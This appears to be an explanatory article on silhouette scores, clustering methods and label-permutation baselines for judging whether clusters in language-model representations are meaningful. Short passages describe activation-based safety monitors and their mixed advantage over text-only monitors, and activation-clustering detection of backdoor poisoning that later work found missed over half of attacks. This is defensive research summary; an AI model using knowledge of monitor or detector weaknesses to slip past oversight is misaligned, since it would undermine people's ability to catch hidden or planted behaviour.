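# Silhouette scores and random baselines for judging clusters in model representations

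## Clusters in model representations and what it means to call them real

A neural network turns every input into lists of numbers before it produces an output. Researchers treat each list as a point in space. When the points for many inputs gather into groups, or clusters, researchers often conclude that the network has learned the categories that the groups resemble. The usual evidence is a silhouette score, a number between -1 and 1 that is high when points lie much closer to their own group than to the nearest other one. Researchers often express this conclusion by calling the clusters real. "Real" has at least four meanings here, and evidence can support one without settling the others.

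### Representations and distance

A large language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a representation of every token, which is a vector (an ordered list) of numbers called activations. The vector's length depends on the model's design. *GAVEL* (2026), a paper on safety monitoring, gives a range of 3,000 to 8,000 numbers for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the weights that training adjusts. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, used Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers and 5,120 numbers per vector. A 20-token prompt produces 820 vectors in that model, counting the input to the first layer, so researchers who want one point per prompt have to choose one vector or combine several. Sahoo and colleagues used the vector of the prompt's last token and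 compared layers, while other researchers average over tokens. Clusters found at one layer and position may be absent elsewhere in the same model.

Two numbers locate a point on a map, and three locate a point in a room. In the same way, a vector of 5,120 numbers locates a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions, and the same distance formulas work there. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points, calculated from the differences between their coordinates. Cosine distance depends only on the directions of the two vectors, not their lengths.

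A small distance means that the network is in a similar internal state for both inputs at that layer and position, but the inputs may still differ in meaning. The distance reflects everything the network has computed by that stage, which can include the topic, language, length and punctuation of the text. Two prompts may be close because both concern tax law or because both end in a question mark. Distances also have no natural unit, so a distance of 12 is large or small only in comparison with other distances in the same layer.

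### External labels and found clusters

External labels put inputs into groups that someone chose without looking at the representations. *LASA* (2026), a paper on the safety of language models across languages, labels the same internal vectors both by the language of the text and by its meaning. A question in English and its Thai translation are in different groups by language but in the same group by meaning. Each set of labels is a partition, which means it assigns every point to exactly one group. Both partitions describe the inputs correctly, but they may differ greatly in how well they match which points lie close together.

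Found clusters are groups that an algorithm derives from the representations themselves. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, took about 500 frequent tokens and, for each one, averaged the vectors that a language model such as GPT-2 computes just before that token appears. The K-means algorithm then sorted the averages into ten groups. These partly matched parts of speech, such as noun and verb, although the algorithm had no information about grammar.

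Agreement between external labels and the geometry of the representations is informative because the labels could have failed to match it. Agreement is less informative for clusters found by an algorithm, which places their borders to fit the points and can produce clusters that look well separated even when the data has no cluster structure.

Clusters found in a model's representations may also disagree with external labels for the same inputs. In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) clustered summaries of the activity inside models solving mathematics problems. They argue that the groups follow the method of solution, such as working through a finite list of cases, more than textbook topics such as algebra. In *JE-IRT*, Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025) fitted a space to models' right and wrong answers, not to activations,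 and found that it only partly matched human subject categories.

### Four claims in one phrase

Statisticians have no agreed definition of a cluster. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, argues that the right definition depends on the purpose of the analysis. People with constructive aims divide data for practical reasons, whether or not the resulting groups differ in any essential way. People with realist aims hope to discover a structure that does not depend on their wishes. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system with a largely constructive aim. The AI company Anthropic uses it to sort conversations by subject, so that analysts can survey a million of them without reading them. A group of conversations can be useful there even if no clear boundary separates it from neighbouring groups.

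A claim about what a model has learned has a realist aim, and "the clusters are real" can then mean any of the following:

- The given labels match the geometry. Points that share a label lie closer together, on the whole, than points that do not.
- The points fall into separate groups. Few points lie between the groups, where one continuous cloud would have many.
- Training produced the groups. They are absent, or much weaker, in a copy of the model whose weights are still random.
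- The groups correspond to their names. A group called "medicine" gathers prompts because they concern medicine, and not because of some other feature that those prompts share.

Labels can match the geometry even when there are no gaps between groups. "Cold", "mild" and "hot" match the position of days on a temperature scale, though the days don't form separate groups. A continuous spread can still be informative. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), the roles that a language model can play vary along one main direction, with consultant and analyst towards one end and hermit and ghost towards the other. A category can also be real in the world but not show up in a particular dataset. In Hennig's example, men and women may answer an attitude survey in much the same way.

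Groups can also exist before training. A network with random weights still tends to send similar inputs to similar vectors, so groups among the inputs may reappear inside it. The architecture may also contribute. In some theories, attention, the operation that mixes information between tokens, drives token vectors towards clusters under weights that the theorist chooses rather than trains. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi, 2026) starts from these theories. In its own mathematical model, training lets the vectors leave the clusters again near the final layers, so training can dissolve clusters as well as create them.

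Clusters get their names last, usually after a person or another language model has read some members of a group and described what they have in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines the claim that language models give much the same answers to open-ended requests. It distinguishes clusters in the geometry, which are dense regions, from groups of responses that express the same idea, and the two need not coincide.

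### An invented example

Suppose a researcher collects 600 prompts, 100 on each of six topics: cooking, gardening, medicine, law, football and astronomy. For each prompt, the researcher stores one vector from a middle layer of a language model. Depending on the prompts and the model, any one of the four claims could fail while the other three hold.

The topics may blend into each other without forming separate groups. For example, prompts about herbs may lie between cooking and gardening, prompts about diet between cooking and medicine, and prompts about malpractice between medicine and law. Points on the same topic may still be closer together on average, so the labels match. If a copy of the model with random weights doesn't show this pattern, training is responsible for it. And if new prompts land in the region of their topic however the researcher words them, the names are right.

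The points could instead split cleanly into 300 questions and 300 instructions. Each half contains 50 prompts from every topic, thoroughly mixed, and the split is missing from the random-weight copy. "Questions" and "instructions" are correct names for the halves, but the six topic labels do not match how the points are grouped.

A model's representations might form six tight groups, one per topic, that appear just as clearly when its weights are random. This could happen if every cooking prompt contains "recipe" and "oven", every law prompt contains "court" and "clause", and so on, because even an untrained network can give similar vectors to prompts that share many words. The groups are separate and match the topic labels, and "topic vocabulary" is a fair name for what the prompts in each group share, but training did not produce the groups.

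Finally, the six tight groups may appear only in the trained model, but the researcher has taken each topic from a different website with its own layout. When the researcher rewrites some law prompts in the cooking site's layout, they land among the cooking prompts. The groups match the labels, are separate and were produced by training, but they group prompts by layout, so calling them "topics" is wrong. A silhouette score for the topic labels could be equally high whether the groups reflect shared vocabulary, page layout or something the model has learned about the subjects.

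### The methods in plain words

K-means divides points into k groups, where the researcher chooses k beforehand. It starts with k initial centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average of its points. It repeats these last two steps until the centres barely move, which keeps the squared distances from points to their centres small. K-means returns k groups even when the points don't form distinct groups.

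HDBSCAN finds dense regions of any shape. If the density of the points is the height of a landscape under water, peaks emerge as islands when the water level falls, and the islands then grow and merge. HDBSCAN discards islands below a minimum size, keeps those that stay distinct over a long fall in the level, and leaves the remaining points unassigned. McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, recommend such methods for exploring data partly because an algorithm that must assign every point to a cluster produces poor clusters when the data has no clear ones, with no indication that they are poor.

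UMAP draws high-dimensional points in two or three dimensions. It links each point to its nearest neighbours and arranges the points on the page so that linked points stay together. Long distances on the page are much less reliable, but researchers commonly interpret them, according to *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025). McInnes, Healy and Melville, who devised the method, warn in *UMAP* (2018) that it can find structure in noise, as people do when they see constellations in the night sky. Rerunning UMAP offers limited protection against this. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026), 1,000 runs on a single structureless cloud produced very stable pictures, with dense patches that reflected only noise.

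A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a label from a model's representations. It computes a score for each possible label by multiplying each number in the vector by a learned weight and adding the results, then predicts the label with the highest score. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers because they measure a network at many places without affecting it. If a probe succeeds on new inputs, the vectors contain information about the label. This doesn't mean that the points form clusters, because a probe's flat boundary can divide a continuous cloud. The network may not have learned the label either, since Alain and Bengio also obtained useful results from probes on layers with random weights.

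A silhouette score needs a null distribution for comparison, because a score of 0.1 may be remarkable for one set of points and routine for another. To build one, the researcher computes the score many times with the structure in question removed, then checks whether the observed score lies outside the resulting spread. What to remove depends on the claim being tested. Shuffling the labels breaks any match between labels and geometry, generating artificial data without groups removes the separation, and using random weights removes the effect of training. Checking whether a cluster is named correctly requires a separate test, with inputs that vary the named feature while holding fixed the features that usually occur with it.

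### What rests on clusters

Claims about what models have learned draw on all of these methods. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used k-means with k set to 10 to sort the emotions into groups, such as one with sadness and grief and another with anger and hostility, and Claude named the groups. The groups are easy to interpret, but their number reflects the researchers' choice rather than a fact about the model. Sahoo and colleagues trained probes that told deductive, inductive and abductive problems apart with 100% accuracy, and their UMAP plot showed three clean groups. However, each type of problem came from its own dataset, so the results would be the same if the vectors reflected only which dataset a problem came from.

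Safety tools use the same geometry. Monitors like the one in *GAVEL* apply a classifier to a model's activations to detect unwanted behaviour, in the hope of catching what the model's text does not reveal. However, *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) cites recent studies in which predictors with access to activations did not consistently beat text-only predictors.

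In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), Chen, Carvalho and colleagues used the silhouette score to help find training examples that an attacker has planted so that a hidden trigger, such as a sticker on a stop sign, will change the network's answer. Their method uses k-means to split the activations for each class into two clusters, and a high score marks the class as suspect. They suggested a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 when no trusted data were available for comparison. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reported that the score was very sensitive to the dataset and the network architecture, and that detection based on it missed more than half of the attacks in tests with one widely used type of image network.

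## How to calculate a silhouette score

Calculating a silhouette score requires a partition of the points and the distance between every pair of points. The formula is the same whether the partition comes from a clustering algorithm or from external labels, so researchers can use it to check an algorithm's output or to test whether topic labels match the geometry of a model's representations.

### The formula

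Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, introduced the calculation. For each point i, it goes as follows:

1. Calculate a(i), the mean distance from i to the other points in its own group.
2. For every other group, calculate the mean distance from i to all the points in that group. The smallest of these means is b(i), and the group it belongs to is the point's "neighbour".
3. Calculate the point's silhouette value, s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i)).

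The silhouette score is the average of s(i) over all points. Some researchers average within each group first so that small groups count as much as large ones. Other names for the score are the average silhouette width and the silhouette coefficient.

Dividing by the larger of the two distances keeps every value between -1 and 1. When a point is closer to its own group than to the neighbouring group, the formula simplifies to 1 − a(i)/b(i). A value of 0.5 then means the neighbouring group is, on average, twice as far away as the point's own group, and 0.75 means four times as far. At 0 the two distances are equal, so the point could belong to either group.

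A negative value means that the point is closer, on average, to another group than to its own. At -0.5, its own group is, on average, twice as far away as the nearest other group. R Documentation's *Compute or Extract Silhouette Information from Clustering*, a manual page for the statistics language R, describes points with negative values as probably in the wrong cluster. That reading is sensible for clusters found by an algorithm, which may have misplaced the point, but it doesn't carry over to external labels. A prompt about malpractice can be correctly labelled "law" and still lie among the medical prompts, and its negative value then reflects how the model represents the prompt rather than an error in the label.

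If a point is alone in its group, a(i) can't be calculated because the group has no other members. Rousseeuw set s(i) to 0 in this case and called the choice arbitrary but neutral. The score also requires at least two groups, since b(i) doesn't exist otherwise.

Multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged, which suits model representations, where distances have no natural unit. Adding the same number to every distance changes the score, so the distances need a meaningful zero, and a distance of 6 has to mean twice as far as a distance of 3.

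### Four points on a line

Suppose four points lie on a line at 0, 2, 5 and 7, with 0 and 2 in one group and 5 and 7 in the other. Each group has two points, so a(i) is the distance from point i to the other point in its group. There is only one other group, so b(i) is the mean distance from point i to the two points in that group.

| Point | a(i) | b(i) | s(i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | (5 + 7) / 2 = 6 | (6 − 2) / 6 = 0.67 |
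| 2 | 2 | (3 + 5) / 2 = 4 | (4 − 2) / 4 = 0.50 |
| 5 | 2 | (5 + 3) / 2 = 4 | (4 − 2) / 4 = 0.50 |
| 7 | 2 | (7 + 5) / 2 = 6 | (6 − 2) / 6 = 0.67 |

The average of the four values is 0.58. The outer points score higher than the inner ones because they are farther from the other group, although all four are the same distance from the other point in their own group.

There are two other ways to divide these points into pairs. With the groups {0, 5} and {2, 7}, the outer points score -0.10 and the inner points -0.50, for an average of -0.30. With {0, 7} and {2, 5}, the outer points score -0.50, because each is 7 away from the other point in its group and only 3.5 away, on average, from the points in the other group. The inner points score 0.14, for an average of -0.18. The points are the same in all three cases, so a low or negative score for one set of labels doesn't show that the points lack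 groups, since they may form groups that don't match the labels.

In the partition {0, 2, 5} and {7}, points 0 and 2 each score 0.50. Point 5 has a mean distance of 4 to the other points in its group but is 2 away from point 7, so it scores -0.50. Point 7 scores 0 by convention because it is alone in its group. The average is 0.125.

Moving the points to 0, 20, 50 and 70 leaves the score for the natural pairs at 0.58. Adding 1 to every distance between the original points lowers it to 0.49.

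### Cost and subsamples

Calculating the score for n points requires n(n − 1)/2 pairwise distances, so doubling the number of points roughly quadruples the work. A set of 600 prompts has 179,700 pairs, which a laptop can process quickly. A set of 100,000 token vectors has about 5 billion. Storing their distances at 8 bytes each would take 40 gigabytes, and computing each distance may involve thousands of coordinates. Software can work in blocks to avoid storing all the distances at once, but it still has to compute them.

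Researchers often score a random subsample. This is reasonable if they report its size and repeat the draw several times to see how much the score varies. Small groups need particular care because a group with 50 of 100,000 points will contribute about one point to a random subsample of 2,000, and a point alone in its group scores 0 regardless of where it lies.

Some software calculates silhouette scores on a subsample by default. R's clara function clusters large datasets by working on random subsets. According to R Documentation, the silhouette function scores only the best of these subsets unless the user requests the full calculation. In the manual's example, that is 46 of 1,000 points. These points are not a neutral sample, because they were selected for the quality of the clustering they produced.

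A faster version of the calculation uses distances to group centres instead of mean distances to points. Rousseeuw mentioned this variant in 1987. For 100,000 points in ten groups, it needs one million distances instead of 5 billion. In the four-point example, the centres of the natural pairs are at 1 and 6. The outer points then score 0.83 and the inner points 0.75, which raises the average from 0.58 to 0.79. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, so a paper should state which one it used.

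### The original purpose

Rousseeuw proposed silhouettes as a plot for inspecting a clustering. Each point has a horizontal bar showing its value s(i), and the bars are grouped by cluster and sorted from longest to shortest. A cluster with long bars is compact and well separated, while points with short or negative bars fit their cluster badly. Rousseeuw recommended the method for compact, clearly separated, roughly spherical clusters.

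One of the examples used a survey in which Belgian political science students rated how different twelve countries were from one another. An algorithm similar to k-means divided the countries into two clusters, one with Western and developing countries and one with four Communist countries and India. The average silhouette score was 0.28. India scored -0.04 and fitted neither cluster well. With three clusters, most of the developing countries, including India, formed a separate cluster, and the average rose to 0.33.

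Rousseeuw also intended the score to help choose the number of clusters, k, as in the comparison between two and three clusters. If k is too small, the algorithm has to merge natural groups, which makes a(i) large. If k is too large, it has to split them, which makes b(i) small because the rest of the natural group is close by. Both errors lower the silhouette values, so the average should be highest at a natural number of clusters. Rousseeuw presented this as a heuristic argument, not a proof. It worked on a standard test set of 75 points that form four visible groups, where k = 4 gave the highest average of all k from 2 to 75. However, k = 2 still scored 0.58, although each of its clusters combined two of the visible groups, so a fairly high score for one partition doesn't rule out a better one.

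A very high average can also be misleading. Suppose that seven points coincide and an eighth lies far away. If the seven form one cluster and the eighth forms another, the seven score 1 and the eighth scores 0, for an average of 0.88. With 1,000 points and one such outlier, the average would be 0.999. Rousseeuw therefore told readers to look at the plot and find out what caused a high average rather than take it at face value.

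### From a plot to a single number

Kaufman and Rousseeuw's textbook *Finding Groups in Data* (1990) gave the silhouette score a larger role. According to Struyf, Hubert and Rousseeuw's *Clustering in an Object-Oriented Environment*, the book came with clustering programs that each produced both a display and an index of the strength of the clustering. Many later users report the index without the display. For example, Chen and colleagues' backdoor detector compares the score for each class with a threshold.

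An overall average can hide large differences between groups. If the six topics in the invented example of 600 prompts average 0.30, all six may be moderately distinct, or three may score 0.60 and the other three 0. These two results would support different claims about the model, and a plot or a list of averages by topic would show which one occurred.

Using the score to judge labels or compare models also changes what is being compared. Rousseeuw chose between two and three clusters using the same points and distances, so only the partition varied. A researcher who scores one set of topic labels has no second partition to compare it with. Scoring those labels in two models keeps the partition fixed but changes the points, and often the number of dimensions and the typical distances too. If one model scores 0.15 and the other 0.10, the difference may be unrelated to how well each model separates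 the topics.

### The usual cut-offs

Without a comparison, researchers often turn to fixed cut-offs. Rousseeuw's 1987 paper contains none. The usual ones come from the 1990 textbook:

| Silhouette score | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0.71 to 1 | Strong structure |
| 0.51 to 0.70 | Reasonable structure |
| 0.26 to 0.50 | Weak structure, which may be artificial |
| 0.25 or below | No substantial structure |

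Many users know these bands only from secondary accounts, which differ. The tutorial site Baeldung attributes the top two bands to Kaufman and Rousseeuw and calls everything lower poor. DataScience+'s *Your clusters are stable. That doesn’t mean they are real* attributes the 0.25 boundary to Kaufman and Rousseeuw. The tutorial site Hyperskill lists all four bands but also says that scores of 0.7 and higher are generally considered acceptable, which would exclude the "reasonable" band.

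Each boundary corresponds to a ratio of distances. If every point had the same score, a score of 0.25 would mean that each point's nearest other group was a third farther away than its own group. At 0.5 the other group would be twice as far away, and at 0.7 a little over three times. The formula does not establish any of these ratios as the threshold for structure.

The lowest band also had a narrower purpose than its current use suggests. A document that an R user asked about in 2003 applied the 0.25 rule to the highest average score across different numbers of clusters. If even the best partition scores below 0.25, it is reasonable to doubt that the points form compact clusters. A low score for a single set of external labels doesn't justify that doubt, because another partition of the same points might score much higher. In the four-point example, the labels {0, 5} and {2, 7} score -0.30,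 while the natural pairs {0, 2} and {5, 7} score 0.58.

The user's clusters scored far below 0.25, but overlap between clusters was acceptable for the research. Maechler (2003), who maintains the R package that calculates the score, replied in *Question about PAM clustering method* that it is one measure of fit, useful in many cases but not all, and that no single statistic can determine what the clusters mean or what the analysis is for.

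### Why a fixed cut-off has no error rate

A statistical test at the 5% level will find an effect in about one in twenty datasets that have none. A silhouette cut-off of 0.5 has no such error rate, because Kaufman and Rousseeuw's bands come with no estimate of how often data without clusters would score that high. No single estimate could apply to every case, because the frequency depends on the number of points, groups and dimensions, on the shape of the data, and on whether the partition came from labels or from an algorithm that searched for a good one.

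Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2020), in *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, measured how often simulated data reach a silhouette score of 0.5, which they describe as an established threshold. They drew points in two dimensions from bell-shaped groups with a standard deviation of 1, varied the distance between the group centres, and ran each setting 100 times. The table gives the percentage of runs that scored at least 0.5 for two groups of equal size.

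| Algorithm and number of points | Centres 1 apart | 2 apart | 3 apart | 4 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, 10 points | 22% | 34% | 58% | 82% |
| K-means, 160 points | 0% | 0% | 22% | 100% |
| HDBSCAN, 10 points | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HDBSCAN, 160 points | 38% | 50% | 87% | 96% |

The same cut-off is stricter in some rows than in others. With k-means and centres 1 apart, runs with 10 points pass more often than runs with 160, probably because small samples often have gaps by chance. At the same separation, HDBSCAN passes in 38% of runs with 160 points, even though the two groups blend into a distribution with a single peak. The calculation ignored points that HDBSCAN left unassigned, which raises the score because these points tend to lie in sparse regions between and around the clusters.

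The cut-off also misses groups that exist. When the centres were 3 apart, k-means assigned at least 80% of the points to the correct group in most settings, yet only 22% of the runs with 160 points reached 0.5. In simulations with 1,000 points and 15 dimensions, Dalmaijer and colleagues found that no untransformed dataset with two equal groups reached the cut-off, even with centres about 8 standard deviations apart. Model representations have thousands of dimensions, so a low score is only weak evidence that they contain no groups.

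Dalmaijer and colleagues estimated an error rate for one setting. In 100 runs of k-means on 120 two-dimensional points with no groups, no silhouette score reached 0.5. This supports the cut-off for similar data, but not for other sample sizes or numbers of dimensions, or for HDBSCAN, which they didn't include in this comparison.

The recommendation to choose the k with the highest score has the same weakness. Hennig and Lin (2015), in *Flexible parametric bootstrap for testing homogeneity against clustering*, point out that it is not based on any analysis of how the score should change as k increases. They propose running the same algorithm and score on simulated data that resemble the real data but have no clusters, to get a null distribution. The researcher can then set a threshold with an approximate error rate. That threshold applies only to that dataset and procedure, and only if the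 simulated data reproduce the relevant features of the real data.

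## What random labels score and how to test against them

For external labels, shuffling the labels many times and recalculating the score each time gives the null distribution. Its average is usually below 0, and can be far below with many small groups, even though random labels make a point no closer to its own group than to any other.

### Why random labels score below 0

Suppose random labels divide the points into K groups of m points each. For any point i, its own group and every other group are random samples of the other points, so the mean distance from i to each group has the same expected value. The silhouette formula compares a(i), the mean distance to i's own group, with b(i), the smallest of the mean distances to the K − 1 other groups. The smallest of several noisy numbers tends to lie below their common expected value, so b(i) tends to be smaller than a(i), and s(i) tends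 to be negative.

For example, suppose the distances from i to the other points average 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and the points are randomly assigned to six groups of four. A mean of four such distances has a standard deviation of 2/√4 = 1. The smallest of the five other groups' means is about 8.8 on average, while a(i) still averages 10. The silhouette value is then about (8.8 − 10)/10 = −0.12.

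The general estimate follows the same steps:

1. Let μ be the mean of the distances from point i, σ their standard deviation, and c = σ/μ.
2. The mean of m distances has a standard deviation of about σ/√m.
3. Let e(r) be the expected maximum of r draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The curve is symmetric, so the expected minimum is −e(r), and b(i) averages about μ − e(K − 1) × σ/√m.
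4. Since a(i) averages μ, the difference b(i) − a(i) averages about −e(K − 1) × σ/√m. Dividing by μ, which is close to the larger of the two distances, gives the expected score:

score ≈ −c × e(K − 1) / √m

The value of e(r) is 0 for one draw, 0.56 for two, 1.16 for five and 1.49 for nine. It is half the expected gap between the largest and smallest draws. *Mean Width of a Regular Simplex* (2011) gives exact expressions for this gap.

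With c = 0.2, K = 6 and m = 4, as in the example, the estimate is -0.12. With 100 points per group, it is only about -0.02. Dividing the same points into more groups lowers the baseline, because b(i) is the smallest of more means and each mean is noisier. For example, dividing those 600 prompts among 60 random labels instead of six lowers the estimate to about -0.15. With two groups, the estimate is about 0 at any group size, because b(i) is the mean for the only other group rather than the smallest of several means.

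The estimate assumes that the labels are unrelated to the distances, that the groups are equal in size, and that the means are roughly normally distributed. It also assumes that c/√m is small, so μ can replace the larger distance, and it uses one value of c for all points, although central and outlying points differ. Unequal groups usually lower the baseline, because small groups have the noisiest means and supply the minimum more often. The formula gives a rough idea of what to expect, but the baseline for a real dataset should come from shuffling its labels.

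### A random baseline for attention heads

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) reports such a baseline for attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. Earlier researchers had identified the heads that a model uses for particular tasks, such as working out who receives a drink in a sentence about two people, and had grouped them by role. Haklay and colleagues built two automated systems on the language model Claude Opus 4.1 to do the same job. One was an agent that designed its own experiments, and the other interpreted a fixed set of results in a single pass. Both grouped the heads according to written descriptions of what each head did.

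To score these groups, Haklay and colleagues needed a distance between heads. Each head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to and another that determines what information it passes on. For every pair, they swapped the first set of weights and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. They did the same for the second set and averaged the two results, using 40 examples of each task. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should change little, so the distance between them is small.

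For the baseline, they randomly assigned heads to groups of the same sizes as in the systems' groupings. The table gives the silhouette scores for five tasks. The last column gives the Kendall rank correlation between the groupings' silhouette scores and their agreement with the experts. This correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Task | Random | Experts | Agent: mean (best) | Single pass: mean (best) | Correlation |
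|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 Small | -0.28 ± 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.03 ± 0.09 (0.12) | -0.08 ± 0.13 (0.21) | 0.74 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | -0.24 ± 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.07 ± 0.10 (0.15) | 0.00 ± 0.08 (0.09) | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | -0.18 ± 0.13 | 0.16 | -0.02 ± 0.17 (0.30) | 0.00 ± 0.10 (0.30) | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | -0.28 ± 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 ± 0.07 (0.05) | 0.02 ± 0.05 (0.06) | 0.32 |
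| Entity tracking | -0.24 ± 0.01 | 0.17 | -0.13 ± 0.02 (-0.09) | -0.09 ± 0.02 (-0.08) | 0.38 |

The random groupings scored between -0.18 and -0.28 on average, likely because the groups were small. In the first task, the experts had sorted 18 heads into six groups, an average of three per group. The formula gives about -0.27 for six groups of three if c is 0.4.

On entity tracking (keeping track of which object is in which box), the agent's groupings averaged -0.13, while random groupings of the same sizes averaged -0.24. The chance level is below 0 because the score compares each head with the nearest of several other groups. The agent's groupings are 0.11 above that level, about eleven times the spread of the random scores. They capture something about what the heads do, though much less than the experts' grouping, which scored 0.17.

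On acronyms, the agent scored farther above its baseline (by 0.16), but the evidence is weaker because that task has only eight heads and the random scores varied by 0.13. All the expert scores were also above the random averages, but those comparisons are less exact because the random groupings matched the sizes of the systems' groups, not the experts'.

Each system produced fifteen groupings per task, so its best score will be high partly by luck and needs to be compared with the best of fifteen random groupings. On acronyms, that baseline would be about 0.05 if random scores are roughly normal. Both systems reached 0.30, so luck alone is unlikely to explain their best scores on that task.

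Higher silhouette scores correlated with closer agreement with the experts on four tasks, but not on the Pythia version of the indirect-object task, where the correlation was 0.03 (p = 0.81). The other four correlations had p-values of 0.02 or less, but these may be too small because the fifteen groupings came from only three separate analyses of the heads and so are not independent. Disagreement with the experts is also not always a mistake. In the Pythia task, the experts had described one head as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts, the head attended most strongly to that token in only 42% of cases.

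### The label permutation test

A permutation test turns the random-label baseline into a p-value, the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one if the labels are unrelated to the distances. For the invented example of 600 prompts on six topics, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the silhouette score for the real topic labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the prompts, so that each topic still has 100.
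3. Recalculate the score. The distances between prompts have not changed, so the researcher needs to compute them only once.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, for example 999.
5. Count the shuffled scores that equal or exceed the real one, and calculate p = (1 + count) / (B + 1).

If none of the 999 shuffles reaches the real score, p is 1/1,000 = 0.001. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why the formula adds 1 to both the count and the number of shuffles, B. Many programs report the plain proportion, count/B, which can be 0 even though the real arrangement of labels is itself one of the possible arrangements. It also produces too many false positives. With 20 shuffles, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 9.5%. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the corrected formula is exact when the shuffles all give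 different arrangements, none of them the original. Ordinary random shuffling allows repeats, which makes the corrected p-value slightly too large and the test slightly cautious.

Researchers should report the distance from the baseline along with the p-value. If the real score is 0.04 and the shuffled scores average -0.02, the topics score 0.06 above chance, and readers can judge whether that is a lot. The p-value alone can't show this, because it also depends on the number of prompts. With enough prompts, a score only 0.001 above the baseline can also have a p-value of 0.001. The distance also matters when comparing models, because a raw score of 0.04 is a larger gain over a baseline of -0.12 than over one of -0.02.

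The same procedure works for measures other than the silhouette score. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used it on a linear probe with 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples, which can fit its training data perfectly whatever the labels are. The paper shuffled the labels 200 times at each layer and reran the whole analysis to measure the probe's accuracy with meaningless labels.

With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. That is small enough for a single test but can be too large when testing many layers. The Bonferroni correction, a common choice, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 40 layers the threshold becomes 0.00125, which requires at least 799 shuffles per layer.

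Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, describe an alternative from brain imaging, where researchers test thousands of locations at once. To apply it to layers, a researcher shuffles the labels many times, scores every layer with the same shuffled labels each time, and records only the highest score. The researcher then compares each real score with the distribution of these maxima. This corrects for searching across layers for the best score, provided that scores in different layers are on a similar scale. If one layer has a much wider spread of shuffled scores than the others, it will supply most of the maxima and hide real results in the other layers.

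Any step that uses the labels has to be repeated in every shuffle. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) studied 75 social roles at five levels, from individual to large-scale, and used the level labels to construct a direction in the model's representations. The evidence that the roles followed the expected order was strong when the researchers kept that direction fixed and shuffled only the labels. It was weaker when they rebuilt the direction from the shuffled labels each time, because part of the original order came from fitting the direction to the labels. The same applies to a silhouette score if researchers used the labels to select coordinates, rescale the space or remove outliers.

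### When there are too few shuffles

Small datasets limit how low a p-value can be. In the earlier example of four points on a line, there are only three ways to form two pairs. The natural pairs have the highest score, but one shuffle in three reproduces them, so p can't be lower than about 0.33 no matter how many shuffles you run.

Two A's and two B's can be assigned to four points in six ways, but swapping the names A and B leaves the groups and the silhouette score unchanged, so there are only three distinct groupings. When K groups have equal sizes, the number of distinct groupings is the number of labelled arrangements divided by K!, the number of ways to rename the groups. Two groups of three points can be formed in 10 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.1, which is too large for a 0.05 threshold. Two groups of four can be formed in 35 ways, which lowers the minimum to 0.029.

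In a small study, it is easy to overlook how few distinct groupings shuffling can produce. Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, compared how the shape of a model's representations changed under three kinds of training. With one training run of each kind, every shuffle only renamed the runs, so no test was possible. They then used three runs of each kind and gave the smallest possible p-value as 1/1,681. Like the silhouette score, their measure does not depend on the names of the groups, so the 1,680 labelled arrangements contain only 280 different groupings, and the minimum is 1/280, or about 0.004. The error did not affect their conclusion, since all their p-values were above 0.9.

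### Tokens from the same prompt

A shuffle has to produce arrangements that would have been as likely as the real one if the labels were irrelevant, a requirement called exchangeability. Independent prompts usually meet it, but individual tokens do not.

Suppose a researcher stores the vectors of 20 tokens from each of the 600 prompts, which gives 12,000 points. Tokens from one prompt share a context, so their vectors are likely to be similar. They also share a topic label, so the real labels keep them in the same group. Shuffling all 12,000 labels would scatter each prompt's tokens over the six groups. The real labels would then score higher than the shuffled ones even if topic had no effect on the vectors, because the real labels keep each prompt's tokens together.

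Responses to the same prompt can be very similar. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* compared language models' responses using text embeddings, vectors that represent the content of a whole text. The median cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, was 0.72 for responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas and about 0.11 for responses to different prompts.

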